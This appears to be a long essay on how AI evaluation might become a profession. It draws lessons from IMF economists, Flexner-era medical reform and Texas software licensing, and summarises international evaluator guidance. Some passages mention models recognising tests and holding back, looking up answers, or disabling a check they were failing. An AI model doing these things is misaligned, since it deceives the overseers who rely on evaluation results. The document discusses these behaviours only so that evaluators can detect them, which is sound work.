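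Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2017), in *The Politics of World Polity*, offer a more political account of the IMF's positions on capital controls and taxation. Staff bring scientific ideas, and the member states' representatives on the board bring material interests. Whether a position becomes established depends on disputes within and between the two groups. If this account is right, the staff's training is a better guide to what they will propose than to what the IMF will do.

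### Did the IMF train them or choose them?

Even if graduates of certain departments favour certain policies, the IMF might have hired people who already agreed with it. The best evidence on this is in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (2024), by Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis. They collected the career histories of 835 mission chiefs, the officials who lead the IMF's work with a particular country, and coded 15,790 conditions that the IMF attached to loans between 1980 and 2016.

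A mission chief who imposes many conditions may be strict, or may have been sent to a country in a bad state. To tell these apart, Lang and colleagues used the fact that chiefs move between countries. In simplified form, their model is:

conditions = country effect + year effect + economic circumstances + mission chief effect + unexplained remainder

Suppose an IMF mission chief demanded more conditions than expected in Ghana and again in Peru. If the chief is later assigned to Jordan, researchers can use the first two postings to predict how demanding the chief will be there. They measure judges' leniency in a similar way, by comparing their sentences across many cases.

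As predicted, an increase of one standard deviation in a chief's measured strictness went with 6% more conditions, or about 2.2 extra. Chiefs who had favoured free markets in earlier postings were more likely to demand market reforms in the current one, and those who leaned to the left were more likely to demand tax increases. A country's economic and political situation did not predict which sort of chief it would get, so the IMF does not seem to have sent its strictest people to the places that needed them most.

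IMF mission chiefs who had trained at departments known for their faith in markets were more likely to require spending cuts and liberalisation. Lang and colleagues found no significant evidence that socialisation inside the IMF affected these leanings. For close allies of the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, the chief's leanings had no statistically significant effect.

These results suggest that hiring doesn't explain everything, because if the IMF had picked only people who agreed with it, the chiefs would have behaved alike wherever they had studied. But students also choose their universities. Someone who already trusts markets may apply to Chicago for that reason and graduate with the same opinion. The study separates the chief's effect from the country's, but it can't fully separate a department's effect from the views its students already held.

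For an organisation that hires experts, it may not matter much whether departments shape their students' views or attract students who already hold them. An AI safety institute that recruited all its staff from one kind of department could reach different findings from one that recruited more widely, even if none of the departments had changed a student's mind.

### The crisis the IMF's economists missed

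In April 2007 the IMF told its members that risks to the world economy had fallen over the previous six months. A financial crisis began that summer, and by the end of 2008 several of the world's largest banks had failed or needed rescue. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the board and is separate from the management, published its account of why the staff had given so little warning.

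The evaluators blamed, among other things, groupthink, by which they meant that a cohesive group, here mostly macroeconomists, looked at problems within a single framework and did not question its premises. Most staff believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. The models they most admired included little about how trouble in banks could spread to the rest of the economy.

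The report also suggested that IMF staff suffered from intellectual capture. The central banks of the large rich countries had better data on their own banks and employed many highly qualified economists. IMF staff were reluctant to challenge these economists and were sometimes in awe of them. The central banks gained this deference without paying for it, and AI evaluators who rely on a company's engineers to explain its model could easily become just as deferential.

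Shared training was only part of the problem. The evaluators also criticised departments that did not share information and a culture that gave staff little reason to express contrary views. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned that changes in finance might have made the world riskier. He had a doctorate from MIT and had taught at Chicago, so the standard training did not stop him from seeing the danger. The evaluation office found that his warning had little influence on the IMF's work.

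Most economists outside the IMF also missed the crisis, so a second opinion from another team of macroeconomists would probably not have helped. The evaluation office recommended hiring people with different experience, including from financial markets, and making it easier for staff to disagree. Both are needed, because hiring people with different experience does little good if nobody listens to them.

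### A consensus that lasted about eighteen months

During the crisis, economists appeared from outside to agree on fiscal stimulus, meaning extra government spending or tax cuts to support a weak economy. In a 2017 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the economist John Quiggin traced the rise and fall of this apparent consensus.

Before 2008, many leading economists thought stimulus was a poor tool for most recessions. During the crisis, some well-known sceptics changed their minds. Martin Feldstein, who had advised President Reagan, supported a large spending programme. With such sceptics now in favour, politicians could reasonably believe that the profession had agreed, and in April 2009 the G20 leaders promised a joint expansion. By June 2010, the rich countries among them had promised to halve their deficits by 2013.

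No decisive experiment had taken place in between. Prominent economists at Chicago and Harvard had publicly rejected stimulus all along. European officials who disliked deficits could also find distinguished economists to support them. In April 2010 Alberto Alesina of Harvard told European finance ministers that well-designed spending cuts could accompany growth. Farrell and Quiggin point out that people outside the profession can't judge the technical arguments, so they look at whether respected economists seem to agree. A few dissenters with enough prestige can destroy that impression.

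The hierarchy that helps economists present a united view therefore also makes their consensus fragile. An objection from a small college might have gone unnoticed, but one from Harvard allowed a finance minister to choose between expert views. The profession may also have been less divided about the effects of stimulus than it looked. When the University of Chicago's business school polled a panel of leading economists in 2012, about 80% agreed that the American stimulus of 2009 had reduced unemployment, but fewer than half agreed that its benefits would outweigh its costs.

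### Two institutions, two readings of the literature

The IMF and the European Central Bank took different positions on fiscal policy. Ban and Patenaude examined the 569 economists whom the two institutions cited on the subject between 2008 and 2013. The IMF cited 347 and the central bank cited 243, which implies that only 21 were cited by both.

They coded each economist's cited work as orthodox (0), mixed (1) or revisionist (2). Orthodox work held that governments should cut their deficits at once, mainly by reducing spending, and that this could help growth. Revisionist work held that countries that could afford it should spend more during a recession and make their cuts later. The IMF mostly took the revisionist view, while the central bank mostly took the orthodox one.

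A statistical model then related these positions to each person's career:

P(Y > j) = exp(αⱼ + Xβⱼ) / (1 + exp(αⱼ + Xβⱼ)), for j = 0 or 1

Here Y is the economist's position and X contains facts about their career, such as years in a central bank. The model compares orthodox economists with everyone else (j = 0) and revisionist economists with everyone else (j = 1). The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A ratio of 1 means no association.

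Economists who had worked in the private sector had about half the odds of holding mixed or revisionist views (an odds ratio of 0.49), as did those who had worked only at the IMF. Those with think tank experience had 1.6 times the odds. Each extra year at the IMF multiplied the odds of being a revisionist by 0.884, which comes to 0.29 over ten years. All else equal, an economist with an even chance of being a revisionist would have about a 23% chance after ten more years there. Recent recruits had roughly twice the odds of being revisionists.

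This could mean that long service makes people cautious. But those who have been at the IMF longest also studied longest ago, when economists taught different things. The model doesn't include where anyone trained, so it can't be used to tell whether the job or the education produced the pattern. Several other results are also weak. The model was fitted to three groups, with 17 career variables and two comparisons for each, which makes 102 estimates. If careers made no difference, about ten of these would still be significant at the 10% level by chance, and the results for the private sector, think tanks and new recruits are significant only at that level.

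Ban and Patenaude also mapped where the cited economists worked, and argue that the map contradicts the usual view of elite American departments as sources of free-market ideas. Berkeley and Northwestern, both on Chwieroth's list, supplied only revisionists to the IMF. The conflict with Chwieroth's work is smaller than it seems, because Chwieroth studied where people had trained and the map shows where they worked. The two studies also cover different policies in different decades.

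The Harvard economists cited by the IMF were split between orthodox and revisionist views, while those cited by the European Central Bank were all orthodox. Each institution could find respectable support for its position in the same department. Common training gave economists on both sides the same way of arguing and some of the same goals, including growth and confidence in government debt, but it did not settle whether governments should cut spending in 2010.

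### Which discipline could train AI evaluators

AI evaluation has no academic core. Most evaluators first trained in other fields, and five disciplines could plausibly supply the core they lack.

| Discipline | What it would bring | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | An understanding of how models work, and skill in capability elicitation (adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows a model's best) | Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, and how people use the system |
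| Statistics | Sampling, the design of experiments, and ways to state uncertainty | Which abilities and harms are worth measuring |
| Psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological tests | Methods for checking construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure | Test-takers that may have seen the questions in training, or can run as thousands of copies |
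| Safety engineering | Analysis of how failures combine to cause an accident, and structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a certain use | Systems whose abilities nobody specified in advance |
| Computer security | The habit of assuming an intelligent attacker, and practice in defeating safeguards | Harm without an attacker, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants |

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, and the test shows why expertise in one field would not be enough. A statistician would notice that ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain. A machine learning specialist might suspect that the model would have gone further with better tools. A psychometrician would ask whether the attack's 32 steps measure one skill or several, because two models could both average 22 steps but get stuck for unrelated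 reasons. A security expert would be most concerned about the lack of active defenders, and a safety engineer would ask what else has to go wrong before such an attack does serious damage.

Machine learning is the most likely field to become the core. It already supplies most of the people who build and run the tests, and its conferences publish much of the research. It also has the closest ties to the companies whose models need testing, which hire many of its graduates. Economics moved towards finance, a rich neighbouring field, in a similar way, without anyone having to plan it. Fourcade and colleagues show that leading economics journals increasingly cited finance research in recent decades, as business schools grew and became important employers of economists.

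Psychometrics covers the field's largest gap, working out what a test result predicts. But knowing how to validate an exam does not teach anyone how to get a model to perform at its best. A joint programme would make more sense than handing the field to either discipline. All students could learn statistics and test validity, specialise in one of the other subjects, and have examiners from outside machine learning. They would agree with one another less readily than economists do. Given what happened at the IMF, that drawback is acceptable, provided they share a way to settle what a test has found.

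Universities have only begun to teach AI evaluation as a separate subject. The International Programme on AI Evaluation, based in Valencia, ran its first course in 2026 and awards a diploma after a few months of study. The University of York has a doctoral centre for the safety assurance of autonomous systems that use AI, which overlaps with evaluation but has a different focus. Elsewhere, the subject is mostly a module or research topic within computer science, and evaluators' own organisations offer short courses.

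A core curriculum takes a long time to have an effect. In Mexico, nearly two decades passed between the first changes to ITAM's curriculum and the governments its graduates helped run. A doctoral student who starts in the autumn of 2026 and takes five years will finish in 2031, but the yearly audits in Illinois begin in 2028, so the first auditors will have trained in something else.

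## How an occupation becomes a profession

A profession is an occupation that controls its own training, entry and standards of work, usually with legal backing. Doctors, for example, decide what medical students learn, examine those who want to practise and discipline those who practise badly, and the state punishes people who treat patients without a licence. Economists share a training but have less control. In the United States, no law stops an untrained person from working as an economist. A licence is legal permission to do certain work or use a certain title. Certification is weaker, because employers can still hire people without it.

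Sociologists have explained the rise of professions in at least three ways, and they disagree about what an occupation needs first.

### Three accounts and what they predict

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found that people usually begin to do the work full time, then set up schools, form an association, win a licence and adopt a code of ethics. He attributed departures from this order to the power struggles common to all occupations. He thought very few occupations would ever have the authority of medicine or law.

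Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) considered its most original point to be that a profession needs knowledge that is neither too general nor too specific. If the knowledge is too general, outsiders think they already have it, and if it is too specific, someone can reduce it to a set of instructions. People learn the knowledge in between partly from books and partly from supervised practice. Wilensky was surprised that other scholars cited this point far less than his measures of professionals' attitudes to their work and his summary of accepted ideas about professions.

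In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson described professionalization as a project to control a market. Customers cannot easily judge a doctor or a lawyer, so in her account practitioners give everyone in the occupation the same training to let buyers know what they are getting. They then persuade the state to keep others out. Their incomes and social standing rise as a result.

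Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) treats occupations as competitors for jurisdiction, his term for an accepted claim to a kind of work. Clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists, for example, all claimed the work of helping people with personal problems. Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (working out what to do when the answer is not obvious) and treatment. Abstract knowledge links the three steps, and an occupation that links them well can take work from a rival, even if the rival already has schools and a code of ethics.

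| Account | What makes a profession | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilensky | Expertise and a service ideal, with institutions that usually arrive in a certain order | An occupation that has all the institutions and still fails |
| Larson | Practitioners who organise to control a market | Practitioners who could restrict entry and refuse to |
| Abbott | Knowledge that wins a kind of work from competitors | A group that takes over work although a rival understands it better |

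### American medicine around 1910

In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching published a report on medical schools in the United States and Canada. Its author, Abraham Flexner, was an educator with no medical training. He visited 155 schools and described each one, often scathingly.

*Abraham Flexner and the reform of American medical education to 1915* (Schmotzer, 1979) reproduces some of Flexner's entries on individual medical schools. At the National Medical University, a Chicago night school that its dean apparently owned, Flexner eventually found a dirty, unused dissecting room with one rotting corpse. The school's "hospital" had two patients. Graduates who had paid their fees in cash for three years could claim a free trip to Vienna. Johns Hopkins, by contrast, admitted only students with a bachelor's degree, and its teaching hospital had 385 beds.

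Many schools were bad because they depended on student fees. Students chose the schools with the shortest courses, and Schmotzer describes how early courses of seven to nine months shrank to four or five.

The number of medical schools peaked at 162 in 1906, according to *Topics of Public Interest*, a medical journal's summary of American Medical Association (AMA) figures. *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick, 2022) reports that closures and mergers reduced the number of schools by 40% between 1905 and 1915. Flexner had recommended closing all but 28 of the schools in the United States.

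The peak came four years before Flexner's report, so the report can't have started the decline. In 1904 the AMA had set up a Council on Medical Education, which proposed standards for admission and teaching. The AAO-HNS Bulletin (2014), a magazine for ear, nose and throat surgeons, says that the council inspected and ranked the schools but kept the results private because it feared losing the support of doctors who had trained at them. The council turned to the Carnegie Foundation instead, on the understanding that Flexner would not mention its findings. The report therefore looked to the public like an outsider's verdict, although the AMA was already pursuing the reform.

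Schmotzer compared the reform before and after 1910 and found little evidence that the report changed its course. He credits advances in medical science and the AMA's persistence. Hiatt and Stockton (2004), in *The Impact of the Flexner Report on the Fate of Medical Schools*, tried to count the schools that closed or merged because of the report. They arrived at 12 of 168, or perhaps 38 including doubtful cases. They relied on comments found by searching the web, so the figures mainly show what later writers believed.

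The licensing boards probably had more effect than the report. Flexner told a meeting of them in 1911 that "the power to examine is the power to destroy", according to *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards* (1911). He wanted boards to set practical examinations and refuse to recognise unfit schools. The following year the boards formed a national federation, which accepted the AMA's rankings of schools as authoritative, according to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*. Students had little reason to pay a school whose diploma might not lead to a licence.

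However, a licensing board could achieve little without a firm standard. *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation*, a guide to the research, describes Illinois as the model of a fully empowered medical board, yet Flexner called Chicago "the plague spot of the country" for medical education. The Illinois board had declared the National Medical University not in good standing and then reversed its decision, although Flexner could find no improvement to explain the reversal.

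### Who gained from the closures

Fewer schools meant fewer doctors, as Larson would expect. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect for every county in the United States between 1900 and 1930. It measured each county's exposure by its distance from the schools that closed, how many graduates those schools had produced, and when they closed. Closures within 300 miles reduced doctors per head by 4%, even though some doctors moved in and others put off retirement.

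Clay and colleagues estimate that the closures reduced infant mortality by 8% and other mortality by 4%. Patients would not be expected to benefit, and might have been worse off, if the closures had only protected doctors' incomes. The researchers suggest that the badly trained doctors may have been doing more harm than good. Cleaner water and milk were also saving infants in these years, so the estimate is right only if these improvements did not arrive sooner near the schools that closed. Still, it's the best evidence that the reform helped patients as well as doctors.

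Most of the medical schools that taught women or African Americans closed, and Howard and Meharry were the only predominantly Black schools to survive. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* notes that several of the Black schools that closed had been thriving at the turn of the century. Black applicants could not simply go elsewhere, because most white schools refused them. A rule that looked the same for every school therefore excluded far more of some groups than others, and average mortality figures do not show which patients lost a doctor.

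Abbott's account best explains why mainstream doctors won. American medicine had competing schools of thought, including homeopaths and "eclectics", who relied heavily on plant remedies. Homeopathic colleges peaked at 22 in 1900 and 1901, and eclectic colleges at 10 in 1901, so both schools were declining before Flexner wrote. The AMA wanted to control the market, but laboratory science had also given mainstream doctors something their rivals could not offer the public, a better link between diagnosis and treatment. A doctor could swab a child's throat, identify the bacterium that causes diphtheria and give an effective antitoxin.

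### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas had restricted the title "engineer" to licence holders since 1937, but thousands of programmers called themselves software engineers. John Speed of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that the restriction could cause them hardship. In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering, with its own licensing criteria. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that the board licensed its first software engineer, Donald Bagert, and then more than 60 others based on their experience.

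The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, asked an advisory panel whether to support the licensing of software engineers. When the panel asked representatives of the Texas board why they wanted licensing, they said it was to assure public safety, a much larger promise than settling the use of a job title.

The ACM's governing council opposed licensing in May 1999, and *Not Now, Not Like This* sets out its reasons. No known test could show who could write programs that never endangered the public. Structural designs had to meet building codes, but programmers had no equivalent. A licence might falsely reassure people that the problem was solved. The Texas rules also applied only to consultants, not to engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. Some council members suspected that engineering bodies saw a growing occupation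 as a source of fees.

Some panel members thought that states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM should help them do it well. The majority replied that the ACM's help would look like an endorsement of licensing. In June 2000 the ACM also left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, a rival association that was friendlier to licensing.

A second ACM task force, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, looked at safety-critical software and unanimously advised against licensing under the existing engineering system. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, they point out that every candidate had to pass a general engineering exam with questions on chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The exams typically took three years to update, and legal challenges had forced the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions. Knight and Leveson doubted that such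 exams could test skill with safety-critical software.

They also worried about who would define good practice. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because the work was not a licensed profession. With a licence, engineers could face such claims, and juries and insurers might then decide what counted as competent work. An engineer might have to choose between the method an insurer preferred and the one that seemed safest.

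### An exam with fifteen new candidates

Supporters carried on without the ACM. A consortium of engineering groups and the Texas board developed a national exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first held in April 2013. Dan Wittliff, then president of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), said the exam gave thousands of software engineers a path to a licence.

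Few took it. NCEES announced in 2018 that the first five sittings had drawn 81 candidates in all, and that it would drop the exam after April 2019. Its rules required a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) gives the numbers of first-time candidates in April 2017 for several exams held once a year:

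| Exam | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 317 |
| Architectural engineering | 90 |
| Industrial and systems engineering | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine engineering | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological engineering | 37 |
| Software engineering | 15 |

Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, pointed out that people were unlikely to take an exam for an occupation that state boards did not regulate. Wittliff had said in 2012 that the consortium did not aim to change the exemptions for engineers who work in industry. Leaving those exemptions in place made the exam easier for software companies to accept, but it also meant that most of their engineers did not need to pass it.

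Wilensky's sequence doesn't explain this failure well. The licence arguably came too early in Texas, which began licensing software engineers before there were any accredited degrees in the field. But by 2013 the occupation had about twenty accredited programmes, as well as associations, a code of ethics and an exam, and the licence still failed.

The ACM's refusal is also a difficulty for Larson's account, since a society of practitioners turned down a chance to restrict entry. Her account can explain the refusal once we consider who stood to gain from licensing. Software engineers mostly worked for companies that could judge their work and were short of staff, so a licence would have done little to raise their pay and would have exposed them to fees and lawsuits. The engineering boards had more to gain, as the ACM had noticed.

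In Abbott's terms, the dispute over licensing software engineers was a contest over jurisdiction. The engineering boards legally controlled a title, but their general exam tested knowledge that was little help in working out why a program might fail. Computer scientists had more relevant knowledge but did not want to make it the basis of a licence. Employers continued to decide who was competent.

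### Must knowledge come before a licence?

The ACM's case against licensing too early applies well beyond software. Its argument runs:

1. A licence tells the public that its holder can do the work safely.
2. Examiners can only justify that claim with a test that separates competent people from incompetent ones.
3. They cannot write such a test until practitioners broadly agree on what competent work requires, and have evidence that it leads to safe results.
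4. Software engineers had no such agreement and little such evidence.
5. People who trust an unjustified licence may neglect other precautions.

A licence would therefore probably do harm until the knowledge had settled. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, Kaner, who had served on one of the ACM's panels, called licensing premature and likely to seriously harm the field.

The fourth premise was well supported. Knight and Leveson reported that a committee was trying to write down the body of knowledge software engineers needed, but had explicitly left out knowledge specific to safety-critical systems. Researchers had done relatively little to test whether the recommended techniques worked.

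Most licences guarantee less than the first premise requires. Engineering exams test for minimal competence, and most states issue a general licence that does not name the holder's speciality. A licence might show only that the holder has passed a basic test and can lose the right to practise. Knight and Leveson replied that a test of minimal competence would have little effect on safety-critical software.

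They may be right about software, but Flexner's work shows a gap in the third premise. He did not need a complete theory of medicine to see that a school without a usable dissecting room was teaching anatomy badly. Experts can often agree on what is clearly inadequate long before they agree on what is best. Excluding the worst practitioners helps if they cause much of the harm, which may have been true in medicine but may not be in software. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose software design many people blame for two fatal crashes, came from one of the world's most experienced aircraft makers.

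Supporters of early licensing also question the ACM's unstated assumption that knowledge will settle if everyone waits. Some members of the ACM's own panel hoped that licensing would help the field mature. If the law requires a licence, students will pay for courses that lead to one, and universities will hire people to teach those courses. A common exam lets examiners compare graduates of different schools, and disciplinary cases leave a record of what went wrong. Licensing also lets people build a career in the work without moving into management or another field.

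In the fullest reply, the software engineer David Parnas (2021) argues in *Software Engineering* that attempts to write down a body of knowledge will never succeed, because the material is enormous, much of it concerns particular tools, and a lot of it is useless within a few years. He would instead list what a software engineer must be able to do, such as apply a few lasting principles to a new design. Legislators would then require a licence for certain kinds of software and empower an authority to enforce it. He thinks progress on licensing makes almost no difference without such a law.

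Medicine partly supports this reply. The boards' use of the AMA's rankings gave schools a strong reason to raise their standards, which years of criticism had not done. But bacteriology and other laboratory sciences came first, and reformers could already point to Johns Hopkins as a model, so licensing spread a standard that some people already knew how to meet.

The software case is weak evidence for either side. Texas licensed software engineers before the field's knowledge had settled, and two decades later there were few students and hardly any exam candidates whose results anyone could study. That counts against the hope that a licence will build a field by itself. However, most software engineers never needed the licence, so nobody tried what Parnas proposes. The exam's end also doesn't prove that the ACM was right about the state of knowledge. The consortium managed to write an exam,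 and NCEES dropped it because too few people took it.

These cases suggest that a licence needs enough knowledge to recognise clearly bad work, and a law or a buyer that makes people get the licence. AI evaluation may soon meet the second condition, because the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 create a demand that Texas never created for software engineers. Evaluators could also already agree that some work is unacceptable, such as a report that omits which version of a model they tested. It is reasonable to keep people out for such faults, but doing so is not enough to certify that those who remain can tell whether a model is safe.

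### Diagnosis, inference and treatment in AI evaluation

Abbott's three steps help to show which parts of AI evaluation are ready for a profession.

Diagnosis means finding out what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator has to interpret a result as well as record it, because different causes can produce the same score. A model that fails to break into a simulated network may lack the skill, may have had poor tools, or may have recognised the test and held back.

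Inference, the least developed step, means working out from the result what could happen when people use the model. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says that an outside auditor of AI agents often has to test small parts one at a time and then judge from the combined results that the whole is probably safe to use. Parts that work well alone can still fail together, and evaluators have no accepted theory of when they will.

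Treatment means deciding what to do about the finding. An evaluator may advise a developer to restrict access, strengthen safeguards or delay a release, but the developer normally decides. A developer who ignores this advice may harm other people, whereas a patient who ignores a doctor's advice mostly harms himself. This is a reason to give some findings legal force, even though evaluators have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept.

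Wilensky's point about knowledge that is too narrow or too vague applies to AI evaluation. Running a published benchmark is narrow work that a computer can largely do by itself. Declaring a system "trustworthy" is so vague that almost anyone could claim to do it. The professional work lies between these two, in choosing the test, judging whether the result reflects the model's full ability, and working out what follows from it.

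### The occupations that already claim the work

At least four occupations have a claim to AI evaluation, and each is strong at a different step.

| Occupation | Basis of its claim | Where the claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Practice in collecting evidence, staying independent and signing an opinion | Knowing how a model fails, and whether a test would reveal it |
| Security testers | They can demonstrate a fault by exploiting it, and often suggest a repair | Estimating how often ordinary use will lead to harm |
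| Machine-learning researchers | They can build tests and get a model to perform at its best | Judging the effects in a hospital or a bank, and keeping a distance from developers |
| Lawyers | They can say what the law requires and who may be liable | Judging whether a test result is right |

People who know the setting where an AI system will be used also have a claim to evaluate it. Fathom, which promotes independent AI assurance (its term for evaluating systems and communicating the results), notes that some firms use doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters as evaluators. It describes the main split as between people who understand how to provide independent assurance and people who understand how AI systems fail.

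For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because members of each occupation can accept the list while believing that their own skill matters most. The interviewees also disagreed about who should accredit or certify practitioners, which determines who controls entry to the profession.

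In the meantime, clients have a large say in what counts as good. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works with each client to define a good result. That makes sense when no benchmark covers the client's problem, such as a carmaker's worry about distracted drivers. But Wilensky found that an occupation that relies on its clients for direction has less control over its members' standards. If each client helps set the standard, an evaluator who sets a harder test may lose the work to one who sets an easier one.

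One occupation does not have to win all the work. Abbott also described cases in which one occupation works under another, as nurses have worked under doctors, or in which two divide the work. Auditors have an advantage with legislators, who know what an audit is and can copy the rules for auditing company accounts. The most likely outcome is therefore that auditors sign the reports and technical specialists do the testing for them. This would be a poor arrangement if the auditor who signed could not justify drawing the conclusion about safety from the test results.

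Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, so people can show competence in a speciality. That would suit a divided field better than a single licence, provided each report names who is responsible for the inference.

Evaluators could strengthen their claim to that step by checking their predictions against what happens after a model's release. The laboratories at Johns Hopkins stood around its hospital, so researchers could see whether their ideas helped patients. AI evaluators often cannot track a model after its release, because the developer holds most of the records of how people use it.

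## What evaluators agree on about testing AI, and what they do not

The fullest statement of what AI evaluators agree on comes from governments. In February 2026 the International Network, which links AI safety institutes and similar government offices, published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. Its members had discussed them in San Diego the previous December. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus".

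The table lists the eight areas from the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, with an example of each.

| Area of consensus | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Before testing a model on network attacks, the evaluator writes down whether the aim is to compare models or to judge the danger to small firms |
| Transparency and reproducibility | The report gives the model version, prompts and settings, so that another team can repeat the test |
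| Performance that suits the purpose | To judge misuse, the evaluator looks for the model's best result. To judge a shop's chatbot, the evaluator uses the shop's own instructions |
| Quality assurance at the design and results stages | Someone reads a sample of transcripts and discovers that the model failed because a file was missing |
| Separate reporting of each evaluation | A chemistry test and a hacking test each get their own description, instead of a single "safety score" |
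| Headline findings that non-specialists can understand | A minister learns that a model finished an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and what kind of network it attacked |
| Stronger validity | The report gives a range of uncertainty, and the model has the tools that real users would give it |
| Different languages and cultures | A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in English gets the same request in Kiswahili |

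Few testers in any field would object to these principles, although the principles exclude some common practices, such as publishing a percentage without an uncertainty range. But two evaluators could follow all eight and still report very different scores, because each would choose their own test, budget and scoring rule.

### Five questions the Network left open

The Network has not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how what a test measures could lead to harm. For instance, an AI model that finds software flaws might let an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers. An evaluator with a risk model can tell which results would matter, but evaluators often run public benchmarks without a particular harm in mind.

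Evaluators also have not agreed on what to prioritize when money and time are short. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute has proposed that evaluators first work out who will use the result and what finding would change the decision, and then start with light tests.

How much evaluators should disclose is also an open question. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute argues for openness by default, with exceptions for questions about weapons, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that might leak into a model's training data. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of their questions to reduce the risk of leaks substantially. Other teams could then read about the method but could not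 repeat the test, so withholding questions conflicts with the Network's principle of reproducibility.

Members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A form designed for multiple-choice maths questions would leave out much that a reader needs to know about a trial with human volunteers.

The last open question is how to test whole AI systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that a model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy. The institute suggests that evaluators list the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and judge the rest against an earlier version, a similar system or a person doing the same job. It still considers comparing results between deployments an open problem.

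Each of these answers comes from a single institute, so they are proposals for a consensus more than part of one.

### The guidance, from objective to debugging

In July 2026 the Network published guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. A hospital might ask such an evaluator whether its pharmacists can rely on a language model to spot dangerous drug combinations.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start with the objective. For example, a hospital choosing between two models needs a test that shows which performs better, but to decide whether one model is good enough, it needs to compare that model's results with those of pharmacists.

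The evaluator then defines the construct, the ability the test should measure. Here it might be "identifying harmful interactions between drugs on one prescription", which excludes advice on doses. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. A model that misreads the patient's chart and a model that knows little pharmacology would both miss the interaction, but a clearer chart would help only the first. To support construct validity, the evaluator also explains how the tasks relate to real prescriptions and what they leave out.

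The evaluator then chooses a test, surveying public benchmarks and reading their questions where possible. Questions from a pharmacy licensing exam would measure something related to the construct but not the construct itself, because an exam question usually names the drugs that matter, while a real chart may list a dozen drugs. The evaluator also checks whether the questions are too easy or too hard, whether there are enough of them, and whether the model may have seen them in training. The evaluator should decide deliberately whether to use automatic scoring, because it leads evaluators to favour abilities that a machine can score easily.

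The protocol is the full procedure, including prompt wording and scoring. The Network wants the scoring to be identical for every model. Prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

During capability elicitation, an evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, because some prompts will score well by luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% reserved for the final score.

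This makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would be left for that score. For a model that gets about 60% right, the standard error would be 7 percentage points with 50 questions, compared with 3.5 with all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more.

Evaluators then write the code, label each version, try a small run before the full one, keep complete logs, and debug throughout. They should read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, because averages can hide serious faults. A model may have looked up the answers online, disabled a check it was failing, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. The company hosting the model may also have been running a degraded version, which evaluators can sometimes detect by comparing a few results with published scores.

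Much of this comes from the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated benchmark tests. The Network takes its principles for designing a protocol from that draft and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step, while adding more specific advice for third-party evaluators. The ten members' agreement is therefore partly agreement with one member, the US, though the others had the chance to object.

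### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers tests that a computer scores automatically, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out:

- safeguard tests, also called red-teaming;
- tests of agents, which use tools over many steps;
- propensity tests of how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users;
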